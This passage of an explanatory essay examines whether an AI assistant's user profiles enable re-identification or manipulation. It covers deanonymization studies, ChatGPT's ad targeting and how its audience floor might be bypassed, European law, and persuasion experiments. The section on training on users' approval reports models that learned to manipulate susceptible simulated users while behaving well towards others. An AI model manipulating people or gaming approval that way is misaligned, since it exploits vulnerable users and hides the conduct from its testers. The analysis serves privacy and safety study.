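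People in some occupations are much easier to identify than others. Counting only confident answers, Wen and Li's models found an average of 51 percent of professors but 6 percent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all on public pages and together usually fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a whole cast. The true difference may be smaller, because the interviews were about using AI at work and included a smaller share of the known facts about actors than about most other groups. Lermen and colleagues saw a similar difference on Reddit, where their program named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people asking for career advice. Many of the people asking for advice had discussed software jobs in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

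People who share sensitive information may also be harder to identify, at least on public forums. Du and colleagues noticed that Reddit users who shared sensitive information tended to hold back identifying details, and those who shared identifying details tended to hold back sensitive information. This offers some protection against blackmail, but it may not extend to assistants. Someone who believes a conversation is private has less reason to avoid mentioning both a sensitive detail, such as a loan, and an identifying one, such as the name of a school.

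In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Lermen suggests that anyone who posts under a pseudonym consider whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are. If so, a language model probably could too, for much less money. At one to four dollars an attempt and a 3.4 percent success rate, a thief would pay roughly $30 to $120 for each person he found. Repeating searches to weed out false matches would raise the cost, and skipping profiles without an unusual job or hobby would lower it.

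AI companies can make it harder to identify people by training their models to refuse. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average success rate on the 143 interviews fell from 75 to 22 percent. But two of the five best set-ups used models that anyone can download and run, and a thief running one of them can leave out such instructions.

Once he has a name, contacting the person is usually easy, since work email addresses and LinkedIn accounts are often public. But the name may be wrong. When the right person had appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific individual 82 percent of the time. A threat meant for Nora could then go to another teacher, who has no loan and would have good reason to call the police.

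Outsiders who already know the user, such as Nora's husband, avoid all of these difficulties.

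## Who can reach one user: the operator and the advertiser

The company that runs Nora's assistant avoids them too. It doesn't have to search for her, because she logs in, and it can tell her whatever it wants in its next reply. So the third premise, that whoever holds a unique profile can reach that person alone, is true of the operator. But the operator could reach her alone even if a million other people had the same profile, and this is the main way the analogy with re-identification fails.

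### Descriptions and addresses

The Facebook experiment used a list of interests both to describe the target and to direct the ad to them, so the list had to fit only one person.

An assistant's operator can single out a user by account number, which it assigns itself and keeps separately from the profile of the user's interests. Thirty-one binary digits are enough to give each of 1.2 billion users a different number, so the operator doesn't need to know a user's hobbies, job or town to identify that user's account.

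Suppose a million users had exactly the same notes as Nora. An advertiser who could select people only by what the notes contain would reach all of them or none. OpenAI, the operator, could still write something different to Nora alone, or to everyone except her. Its message would reach her even if her notes were wrong, whereas a thief who relied on them could be misled. For example, if the notes still placed her in Leeds after she moved to York, the thief would look for her in the wrong city.

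Many protections against re-identification therefore do little against an operator. If Nora's notes were made vague enough that a thousand users shared them, a thief would find it much harder to find her, but the operator would lose only some detail about her and could still reach her directly. Even a user who switches memory off still gets an individual reply to every message.

An operator that wanted to manipulate people might prefer attributes that many users share, because it could test messages on those users. Suppose 5 percent of users with money worries accept an offer in one wording and 6 percent accept it in another. The operator would need about 8,000 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It could easily find 16,000 users with money worries, but not 16,000 beekeeping chemistry teachers in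 Leeds, and Nora's reaction alone would be almost no evidence about which wording works better.

Having this access doesn't show that any operator abuses it. OpenAI promises in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that it doesn't optimise for time spent and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. These promises are about OpenAI's conduct, so they would protect Nora to the same extent if her notes were ordinary.

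### What distinctive details add

A distinctive profile could still help the operator tailor a message, even if the operator doesn't need it to reach the user. An assistant could mention a loan if Nora's profile showed only that she was short of money, but if it also showed that she kept bees, the assistant could suggest a small loan for new hives, which she might find easier to justify to herself.

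Detailed profiles are more useful for this purpose because of their detail, not because they also tend to be unique. If another woman in Leeds had the same ten notes as Nora, the message about hives would suit Nora just as well, and it would suit the other woman too. A profile can also be unique without being useful. The combination of full birth date, sex and ZIP code is unique for most Americans but gives a manipulator hardly anything to write about.

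OpenAI already offers advertisers some tailoring. Its *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, describes AI tools that can write or adapt an ad, including by fitting it to the context of a user's interaction. Advertisers may not set up these tools to reveal, infer or imply access to private information about a user. This rule should prevent an ad that mentions Nora's sister. It also means that an ad fitted to Nora's conversation should look much like any other, so she may not notice the tailoring. Experiments are needed to test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive.

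### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

An advertiser can't write in Nora's conversation directly and has to go through OpenAI's system. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. At first only large companies could afford them. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* (2026), an article on a marketing news site, gives the original minimum spend as $200,000 to $250,000. OpenAI lowered the minimum to $50,000 in April and removed it in May, when it opened its self-service system to all US businesses. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had tens of thousands of advertisers and was showing ads in more than 40 countries.

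OpenAI shows the ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. They are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's replies. An advertiser supplies the text and picture, sets a maximum bid, and can add "context hints", which describe the conversations in which the ad would be relevant. If several ads are eligible, OpenAI chooses between them by auction, based on the bids and how relevant each ad seems.

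Context hints work differently from Facebook's interests. Facebook showed an ad with 22 interests only to people who had all 22. OpenAI explains in its introduction for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, that hints guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords. If an advertiser entered "chemistry teacher in Leeds who keeps bees", the system might show the ad to any beekeeper. A longer hint doesn't necessarily mean a smaller audience, so N_P has no equivalent here.

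Published accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also uses past chats and memory. In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported on 31 August that what ChatGPT remembers "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reported that earlier chats do count when ads are personalised. The disagreement mostly disappears once the accounts are sorted by region:

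| Region | Ads began | What OpenAI uses to choose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | February 2026 | The current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| United Kingdom | By August 2026 | The current chat and a few details such as location; past chats and memory only with the user's consent |
| European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland | Late August 2026 | The current chat and a few details such as location; personalised ads not initially available |

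Pogorelec's article doesn't name a region, but it matches the email OpenAI sent to European users, which PPC Land describes in *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. Cornelißen was explaining OpenAI's privacy policy for the EU, which allows personalised ads, though OpenAI had not yet introduced them there. The trade publication Digiday reported the British arrangement. So Nora's separation and her loan should affect the ads she sees only if she is discussing them at the time or has agreed to OpenAI's request to personalise her ads.

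OpenAI doesn't allow ads near sensitive topics, and gives health, mental health and politics as examples. In letters to AI companies before the launch, US senator Edward Markey (2026) asked whether someone who had talked to ChatGPT during a crisis might later see ads based on that conversation, even if none appeared during it. A rule about where ads appear can't prevent that by itself. OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics don't include debt, though the company forbids advertisers to upload data about people's financial distress.

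### Contact lists and the floor of 25,000

An advertiser that already knows whom it wants to reach can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI compares the list with its users' accounts and can show an ad only to the people who match. Jeremy Corbyn's campaign chiefs used a similar tool on Facebook.

In October 2026, the news site 404 Media tested OpenAI's ad system by running two ads, both warning users that ChatGPT wasn't private and that OpenAI hired people to read their chats (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*). The site used hints to target people discussing privacy or current technology. Cox found that practically anyone could become an advertiser and upload a list of people to target.

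OpenAI replied that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown", and that a list used to select people needs at least 25,000 matched users. The test showed what the system offers advertisers. It wasn't an attempt to reach one chosen person, so it is much weaker evidence about nanotargeting than the Facebook and LinkedIn experiments.

Cox describes the minimum as 25,000 entries, but OpenAI counts only the entries that match a user. If 40 percent of the addresses on a list belonged to ChatGPT users, an advertiser would need 62,500 addresses.

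The effect of this audience floor can be expressed in bits. Isolating one of 1.2 billion users takes about 30.2 bits. Narrowing them down to a list of 25,000 takes

log2(1,200,000,000 / 25,000) ≈ 15.6 bits,

so the floor withholds the other

log2(25,000) ≈ 14.6 bits.

The amount of identifying information withheld from advertisers depends only on the minimum audience size, so it would be the same if ChatGPT had half as many users. LinkedIn withheld about 8.2 bits once it enforced its minimum of 300 members.

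An advertiser that uses a list already has Nora's email address or phone number and could contact her directly. Advertising on ChatGPT lets it show Nora an ad beside a conversation, perhaps while she is asking about something related, but doesn't give it her profile. Dellinger (2026), in *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads*, notes that OpenAI doesn't even show advertisers which people on a list it has matched.

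### Filters applied after the list

The floor protects users more if it applies to the audience that remains after the advertiser's other choices, not only to the list. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* covers one of those choices, excluding a second list. Without a further check, an advertiser could include a list of 25,000 people and exclude everyone on it but Nora. OpenAI blocks this by requiring 25,000 matched users to remain after the exclusions.

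But advertisers can also filter by location and device. According to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*, they can choose among five platforms, including the iOS app and the desktop website, and most campaigns can target cities and, in some places, postal codes. The document gives no minimum size for the audience left after these filters.

Suppose a lender uploads a list of 25,000 matched customers spread evenly across the United Kingdom, which has about 69 million people. Limiting the ad to Leeds would leave

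25,000 × 800,000 / 69,000,000 ≈ 290 customers.

Filtering by a postal district with 25,000 residents would leave about nine people, and also choosing one of the five platforms might leave two. If the lender had deliberately filled the list with people from other parts of the country, Nora could be the only one left, and the location filter would have supplied all 14.6 bits that the floor was supposed to withhold.

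The calculation assumes that OpenAI checks only the lists. OpenAI may have another safeguard that it doesn't describe to advertisers, since at launch it promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". The earlier failures at Facebook and LinkedIn are a reason to test the floor and the promise on consenting targets before relying on either.

OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matched users no longer applies to campaigns that use lists only to exclude people, as PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports. The original rule of July 2026, described in PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*, covered every use of a list. The exception usually makes sense, because a small inclusion list narrows an ad to a handful of people, while a small exclusion list leaves nearly everyone. But it is less reassuring when a campaign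 also targets a small enough area, where excluding a few dozen residents might leave very few.

Even if the filter worked, Nora might not see the ad. She would have to be on a plan with ads and have a conversation in which OpenAI was willing to show one, and the ad would have to win the auction. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid using contact lists in the EEA and Switzerland while personalised ads are unavailable there.

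### What a click reveals

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views, clicks and purchases, but not chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection). A user who only sees an ad probably reveals little else to the advertiser. AI Beat (2026), a site that summarised a technical analysis of the system, reports that the pictures in ads come from OpenAI's servers and not the advertiser's. Nora's browser therefore doesn't contact the lender when it displays the picture.

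Totals protect individuals less when they cover only a few people. If a campaign could reach only Nora, the lender would learn from a report of one view that she was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI updates these figures about every 15 minutes. The lender could also run several versions of the ad with different filters and see which one got a view, much as Aleksandra Korolova learned a friend's age on Facebook. Both methods require an audience of about one person, so they would work only if the filters can get around the floor on audience size.

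If Nora clicks the ad, the lender can learn more about her, however large the audience is. Its website receives her IP address and can read any cookies it previously stored in her browser. Advertisers can also add tags to the link that record which campaign, group of ads and individual ad the click came from.

Suppose the lender runs the same ad in two groups, one with the hint "planning home improvements" and the other, if OpenAI accepts it, with the hint "worried about hiding a debt". When Nora clicks, the tag shows which group the ad was in. If it was the second, the lender has a reason to suspect that she is hiding a debt, though no proof of what she typed, because hints are only guidance. If she then fills in an application, the lender can link that suspicion to her name.

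OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) prohibit advertisers from combining the reports with other data in a way that identifies anyone, and its terms for ad tools prohibit advertisers from inferring sensitive information about people. OpenAI can suspend an advertiser that breaks these rules, but it would have difficulty catching the lender, because the lender would make the connection in its own records.

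Users can also tell advertisers things directly. If Nora messages a business through its ad, the business sees what she writes to it, but not the rest of her chats.

Much more information can flow from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* cover tools that advertisers use to send it their customers' email addresses, website visits and purchases, which helps OpenAI measure whether ads lead to sales. According to Digiday's account of the policy, OpenAI can also use information from advertisers to personalise ads for people who have agreed to that. So the operator may learn what Nora does on other websites, while the advertiser gets only totals and whatever her click reveals.

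### Meta's chatbot and Claude

Markey's letter to Anthropic mentions Meta's plan, announced in October 2025, to use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise ads on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who discusses a separation with the chatbot and later sees an ad for a solicitor on Instagram may not connect the two. Users have a fair chance of seeing the connection in ChatGPT, because the ad appears below a conversation that is often about the same subject.

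Meta's arrangement could also let an advertiser single out a user whose combination of interests is unique. Meta's advertisers have long been able to select people by interest, and if something a user said in a chat became one of those interests, an advertiser could select it without seeing the chat. Whether this could isolate one user depends on how Meta converts conversations into advertising categories and how many categories an advertiser can combine.

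Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads. Without ads, a lender can't use contact lists or tagged links to reach Nora or learn about her through Claude. But Anthropic is still an operator. It has an account for each user and sends a separate reply to each message. A company that sells subscriptions also has its own reason to influence her, because it wants her to keep paying.

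### Singling out in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any "identifiable" person, and British law has kept a very similar definition. Under Recital 26, part of the introduction that courts use to interpret the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, "such as singling out". Cost, time and the available technology help determine what is reasonably likely.

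The recital's reference to singling out can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, which the EDPB favours, distinguishing someone from others is enough to identify them. On the narrower reading, singling out is only a step towards identification, because the recital calls it a means "to identify the natural person". The difference matters for an advertising network that knows a browser only by a code, and perhaps for people who use ChatGPT without logging in, but hardly for Nora, whose account is linked to her email address or phone number.

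In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a related question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the means of linking the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the board hadn't told the commenters about Deloitte.

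The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who has it. The comments were personal data for the board, which could link them to their authors. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had a reasonable way to identify the authors. But even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone, the board had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the board could identify them when it collected the comments.

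By the same reasoning, the tag on Nora's click could be personal data for a lender that has her application but not for a consultant who receives only a column of tags. The case didn't involve a company that uses codes to send people different messages, so it leaves open whether singling someone out in that way is enough to identify them.

A company can still use data classed as personal to target someone, but it needs a legal basis. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's EU policy relies on consent for personalised ads and on "legitimate interest" for generic ads. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. The law therefore gives European users a say in whether OpenAI uses their past chats for advertising, even if those chats don't make them unique.

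In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify them. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went further than the court's decisions and would significantly narrow the definition. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. If it takes effect, an advertising company that knows people only by codes might argue that it holds no personal data about them. OpenAI could not plausibly make that argument about a named user's account under either the current or the proposed definition.

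## Whether knowing the individual makes manipulation work

OpenAI can write to Nora alone, and it may have notes about her loan and her separation. The fourth premise is that such knowledge makes manipulation more likely to succeed. This is a claim about how people respond to messages, so it can't be tested by counting how many people are unique. Researchers have tested parts of it with advertisements, political messages, debates and, most recently, a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

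### Manipulation, persuasion and personalisation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator deliberately and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what affected the decision.

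Persuasion, by contrast, openly gives people reasons that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion is also open, but it leaves the victim only one reasonable option. By these definitions, a thief who threatens to tell Nora's sister about the loan is coercing Nora, because she knows what he is doing. Some philosophers would also call this manipulation, since it puts pressure on her. To make the threat, the thief needs to know a secret and an address, but very little about Nora's character. The lender who writes late in the evening that her family need never find out is more clearly manipulating her, provided she doesn't know that he chose the hour and the wording to suit her.

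Most personalisation is neither hidden nor exploitative. An assistant that gives Nora short answers because she likes them is doing what she wants. But if its profile of her records that she doubts her own judgement about money, the assistant could use this to help her, by setting out the total cost of a loan more carefully, or to manipulate her, by mentioning that most people in her position accept the offer.

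Susser and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people who seem to be depressed. The ads appear only at the times of day when those people are thought to feel worst. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulative because the timing works on people without their knowledge, even though the ad may be true, the treatment may help, and a bad evening is arguably exactly when a depressed person needs to see the ad. They think manipulation always does some harm to a person's ability to make their own decisions, even if the outcome is good, but that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify it.

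*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy. The fourth premise concerns only how often manipulation succeeds, so it doesn't depend on who is right. But the definition makes the premise hard to test, because an experiment would have to show both that somebody changed their mind and that the influence was hidden and exploited a weakness.

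### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

European law prohibits only some of what Susser and colleagues would call manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The technique must also have caused significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

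The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. Such a system may break the law if its influence leads to significant physical, psychological or financial harm. Pushing Nora into a ruinous loan could meet that standard, but persuading her to keep a subscription for another month probably couldn't. However, the Commission's *Recital 29* page, which gives the official explanation of the ban, notes that harm can accumulate over time. It adds that ordinary lawful advertising doesn't count as harmful manipulation in itself.

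The law is broader than the philosophers' definition because it covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, and it doesn't require anyone to intend manipulation. So a company could break it if its system had picked up manipulative techniques during training. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, as long as the company has taken suitable precautions.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems from exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", again only if significant harm is likely. According to the guidelines, "specific" refers to membership of a vulnerable group, not a characteristic unique to one person. Being over-indebted, even temporarily, may qualify. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting a lonely person may still break the first prohibition.

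European consumer law usually assesses a practice by how it would affect an average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this test may not help with highly personalised messages. The Commission's guidelines therefore allow authorities to consider the effect on the particular person instead.

Companies that break the prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. Another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, written about a year after the prohibitions took effect, reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action. It is therefore unclear how much harm a personalised conversation would have to do to be prohibited. The Act protects people in the EU,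 so it wouldn't normally help Nora in Leeds.

### Rare attributes and useful ones

The main weakness in the argument from uniqueness to manipulation is that uniqueness measures how much someone differs from other people, not how open they are to influence.

A profile might describe a man in Orkney who plays the serpent (an old wind instrument), collects Hungarian matchbox labels and prefers metric units. He is almost certainly unique. Someone could use the profile to offer him matchbox labels, but they would learn very little from it about how to sell him a bad loan.

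Suppose a profile contains only the fact that the user's mother died last month. Roughly 650,000 people die in the United Kingdom each year. If each leaves five close relatives, more than three million people have been bereaved within the past year, or about one person in 21. Knowing that someone is among them provides 4.4 bits of information, but singling out one person in the country takes 26. A dishonest funeral company or a fake medium could still find that fact very useful for manipulating the user.

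Nora's profile contains both kinds of attribute. The shares in this table are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

| Note about Nora | Share of users it fits | Bits of information | Value to a dishonest lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaches chemistry | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | Very little |
| Keeps bees | 1 in 500 | 9.0 | A topic for an ad |
| Separated this year | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | A sign of stress and new expenses |
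| Hasn't told a relative about a loan | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | A secret to play on |
| Doubts her own judgement about money | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | A reason she might defer to advice |

If the last three notes were unrelated, about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would match all of them. Separation often causes money problems, so the real number is probably higher. A lender who could reach these users would not need to know which of them keeps bees.

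Deleting her job and her hobby would remove 19 bits of identifying information but hardly reduce the lender's advantage. Deleting the other three notes instead would remove most of that advantage and leave a thief much less to use against her, though the thief could still find her. Hiding people's rarest attributes to prevent re-identification may therefore do little to protect them from manipulation.

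Susser and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents, published by an Australian newspaper in 2017, that described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target ads. Millions of teenagers feel that way at some point, so an advertiser with this information wouldn't have needed to single any of them out.

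Distinctive facts do help with one kind of manipulation, impersonating someone the victim knows. A thief who writes as the treasurer of Nora's beekeeping club and mentions the mites in her hives is more believable than one who writes as her bank.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence that knowing a person's personality makes it easier to influence them comes from experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by interests that tend to go with a trait such as extraversion. Ads that matched the trait led to more clicks and purchases than ads that didn't.

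These experiments have the considerable strength that they recorded what people did, but they are evidence for targeting large groups. Extraverts are a big part of the population, and the researchers didn't need to know anything else about the people who saw the ads.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the ads. Facebook's system, which is designed to show ads to the people most likely to respond, selected which members of each audience saw which ad. The people who saw the matching ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one.

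An invented example shows how this could produce a false result. Suppose that 2 percent of keen make-up buyers purchase a product after seeing an ad for it, whichever version they see, and that 0.5 percent of other people do. If Facebook happens to show the matching ad to a group that is 60 percent keen buyers, the purchase rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

If only 40 percent of those who see the other ad are keen buyers, its rate is 1.1 percent. The matching ad then appears to be 27 percent more effective, even though the wording made no difference. This makes the size of the effect in the real experiments uncertain, but it doesn't show that personality matching had no effect.

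Matz, working with another team, later tested messages written by ChatGPT. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises four studies with 1,788 participants, on subjects including exercise, environmental protection and charity. The personalised messages had significantly more influence than the non-personalised ones. Facebook's system played no part in choosing who saw them, so the earlier objection doesn't apply. However, some of the results were ratings of how persuasive people found a message or how much they were willing to pay, which are weaker evidence than a purchase.

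### Political messages and debates

Studies of political persuasion have mostly found that personal data adds little. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts compared political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual participants with messages it had written for everyone. The tailored messages were no more persuasive on average. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that in large studies more generally, tailoring adds little to a good set of generic instructions.

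Francesco Salvi and colleagues got a different result in a 2025 study of short online debates. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received demographic information about the participant. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, but had no clear advantage without it.

Showing that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The two versions can be almost equally persuasive even if only one clearly beats human debaters, because a small change can move a result across the threshold for statistical significance. The debates are therefore better evidence that a model with personal information can be very persuasive than that the information makes it so.

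*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared personalisation with other ways of making a model more persuasive. The researchers personalised the model's arguments using people's demographic data or their initial opinion on the issue. They did this through instructions, extra training, and a second model that predicted which reply would persuade a particular person most. According to Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues in *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its general training or the rhetorical strategy it was told to use.

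If this also holds outside politics, a company that wanted to influence its users would gain more from improving its model than from studying their profiles, and the improvement would work on everyone. The finding is less relevant to Nora's loan, because her secret and her self-doubt bear directly on the decision that a lender wants her to make, while someone's age and initial opinion of a tax policy may reveal little about which argument would change their mind.

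People also reveal things about themselves during a conversation with a chatbot. If Nora replies that she couldn't bear her sister finding out, the chatbot has something more useful than her age, even with memory switched off. This may be partly why giving a model demographic data in advance adds so little.

A model may also adapt its persuasion to the topic without having a profile of the user. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) examined conversations between five models and simulated users who hadn't asked to be persuaded. The models used persuasive techniques in nearly all of the conversations, mostly logic and figures, but relied more on emotion when the topic was mental health. The study counted techniques and didn't measure whether they would work on real people.

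### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to Nora's situation. They asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The ordinary version forgot everything between sessions. The second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a description of the person based on a questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life, which typically took 26 minutes.

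Participants rated both personalised versions as much more personal than the ordinary one. But they didn't feel closer to the personalised versions, report revealing more to them, or regret more of what they had revealed. Feelings of closeness grew by about the same amount over the five days with all three versions, which suggests that repeated use mattered more than the information the chatbot had about them.

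On the last day, the researchers tested whether people relied on the chatbot too much. It suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of a bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Those who had used the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

After the first session, participants with either personalised version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, with standardised effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.41 (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too soon. But the version with memory had nothing to remember yet in the first session, so its instructions about how to personalise may explain the result better than any knowledge it had. A manipulator could also avoid the problem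 by using the profile without mentioning it.

Two results suggest a possible risk from memory. People who had used the version with memory accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, with an effect size of 0.17. The number of personal details they revealed also rose faster from day to day. If this effect is real, it could reinforce itself, because people would reveal more to a chatbot that remembers more, which would give it more to remember. However, these analyses were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for the many comparisons they made. Averaged over the five days, people who had used the version with memory revealed 3.3 details per conversation, compared with 3.0 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

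The study is good evidence that a few days of memory don't make people dramatically more dependent on a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because the chatbot wasn't trying to exploit anyone. In a pilot with 119 people, the chatbot escalated the emotional content of some conversations, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. They also planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

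Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier randomised trial, by Kirk and colleagues in 2025, in which some chatbots could see a user's previous chats. Access to these chats had no effect on how much people enjoyed using the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to think of the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. People may be less guarded with a friend, though the trial didn't show that anyone exploited this.

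### Training on users' approval

Those experiments tested what happens when a model has information about a person. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues studied whether a model would learn to look for vulnerable people by itself. They trained language models to win the approval of simulated users, only some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate the susceptible users while behaving acceptably towards the rest.

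The models learned to do this without being instructed to, because the training rewarded approval and manipulating some users was a good way to get it. A company could therefore end up with a manipulative assistant without wanting one, and might not notice if it tested the assistant mainly on people who weren't susceptible. Article 5's lack of an intent requirement matters in cases like this.

The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would be susceptible to manipulation or how badly it would harm them. But the models needed only cues that distinguished one type of user from another, so it didn't matter whether any susceptible user was unique.

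### Why the results differ

The results may be mixed because the studies used different information. Personality traits and demographic categories describe people in general terms, while an assistant's notes may record what somebody fears or regrets. Such notes would probably be more useful to a manipulator, but researchers have hardly tested this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalised a model's messages.

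The length of the exchange probably matters too. If a message relies on a wrong guess about the reader, it fails, but a chatbot can try something else. Li and colleagues suggest that conversations could create a tighter feedback loop than social media does. An assistant can ask what is bothering someone, see which explanation they accept, and, if it has memory, repeat that approach the next day. Users may also be easier to persuade to share personal information once they trust the assistant. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the five-day study provides little support for it, though months of use could have effects that five days don't.

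Studies also disagree because they measure different things. The political studies mainly measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations using different emotional language or personalities. These differences affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether people donated. Similarly, a message might make Nora feel that a lender understands her without getting her to sign anything.

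Average results can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose that 2 percent of users are susceptible to a particular manipulative message, and that it raises the share of them who accept an offer from 10 to 40 percent. If everyone else still accepts 10 percent of the time, the overall rate rises only to

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40% = 10.6%.

A trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, or about 30 in each group if it included only susceptible people. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 24 million people. A trial could therefore find that personalisation makes little difference on average even if it seriously harms a minority. Such a finding isn't evidence of that harm, and Li and colleagues warn that searching a trial's results for a vulnerable subgroup can easily produce false findings.

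None of the trials with real participants measured manipulation directly. A tailored message can persuade someone by giving accurate reasons that matter to them, which most people would not object to, or it can change their opinion by exploiting a weakness. Researchers who record only the change of opinion can't tell which happened. The meta-analysis found that studies almost always report outcomes such as attitudes or compliance, without measuring the psychological processes behind them. The failure of tailored political arguments is also weak evidence of how a lonely or indebted person would respond to someone who exploited their loneliness or debt.

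The fourth premise is therefore plausible for profiles that reveal a relevant weakness, but nobody has shown how much difference such a profile makes. Testing this by talking people with debts into bad loans would be unethical, but researchers could ask consenting users of an assistant to choose between two equally good savings accounts, and have the assistant recommend one. One group would get a message that draws on a distinctive but harmless attribute, such as beekeeping, a second would get one that draws on a common weakness, such as self-doubt about money, and a third would get a generic message. Asking everyone afterwards why they chose their account would help show whether they noticed the influence.
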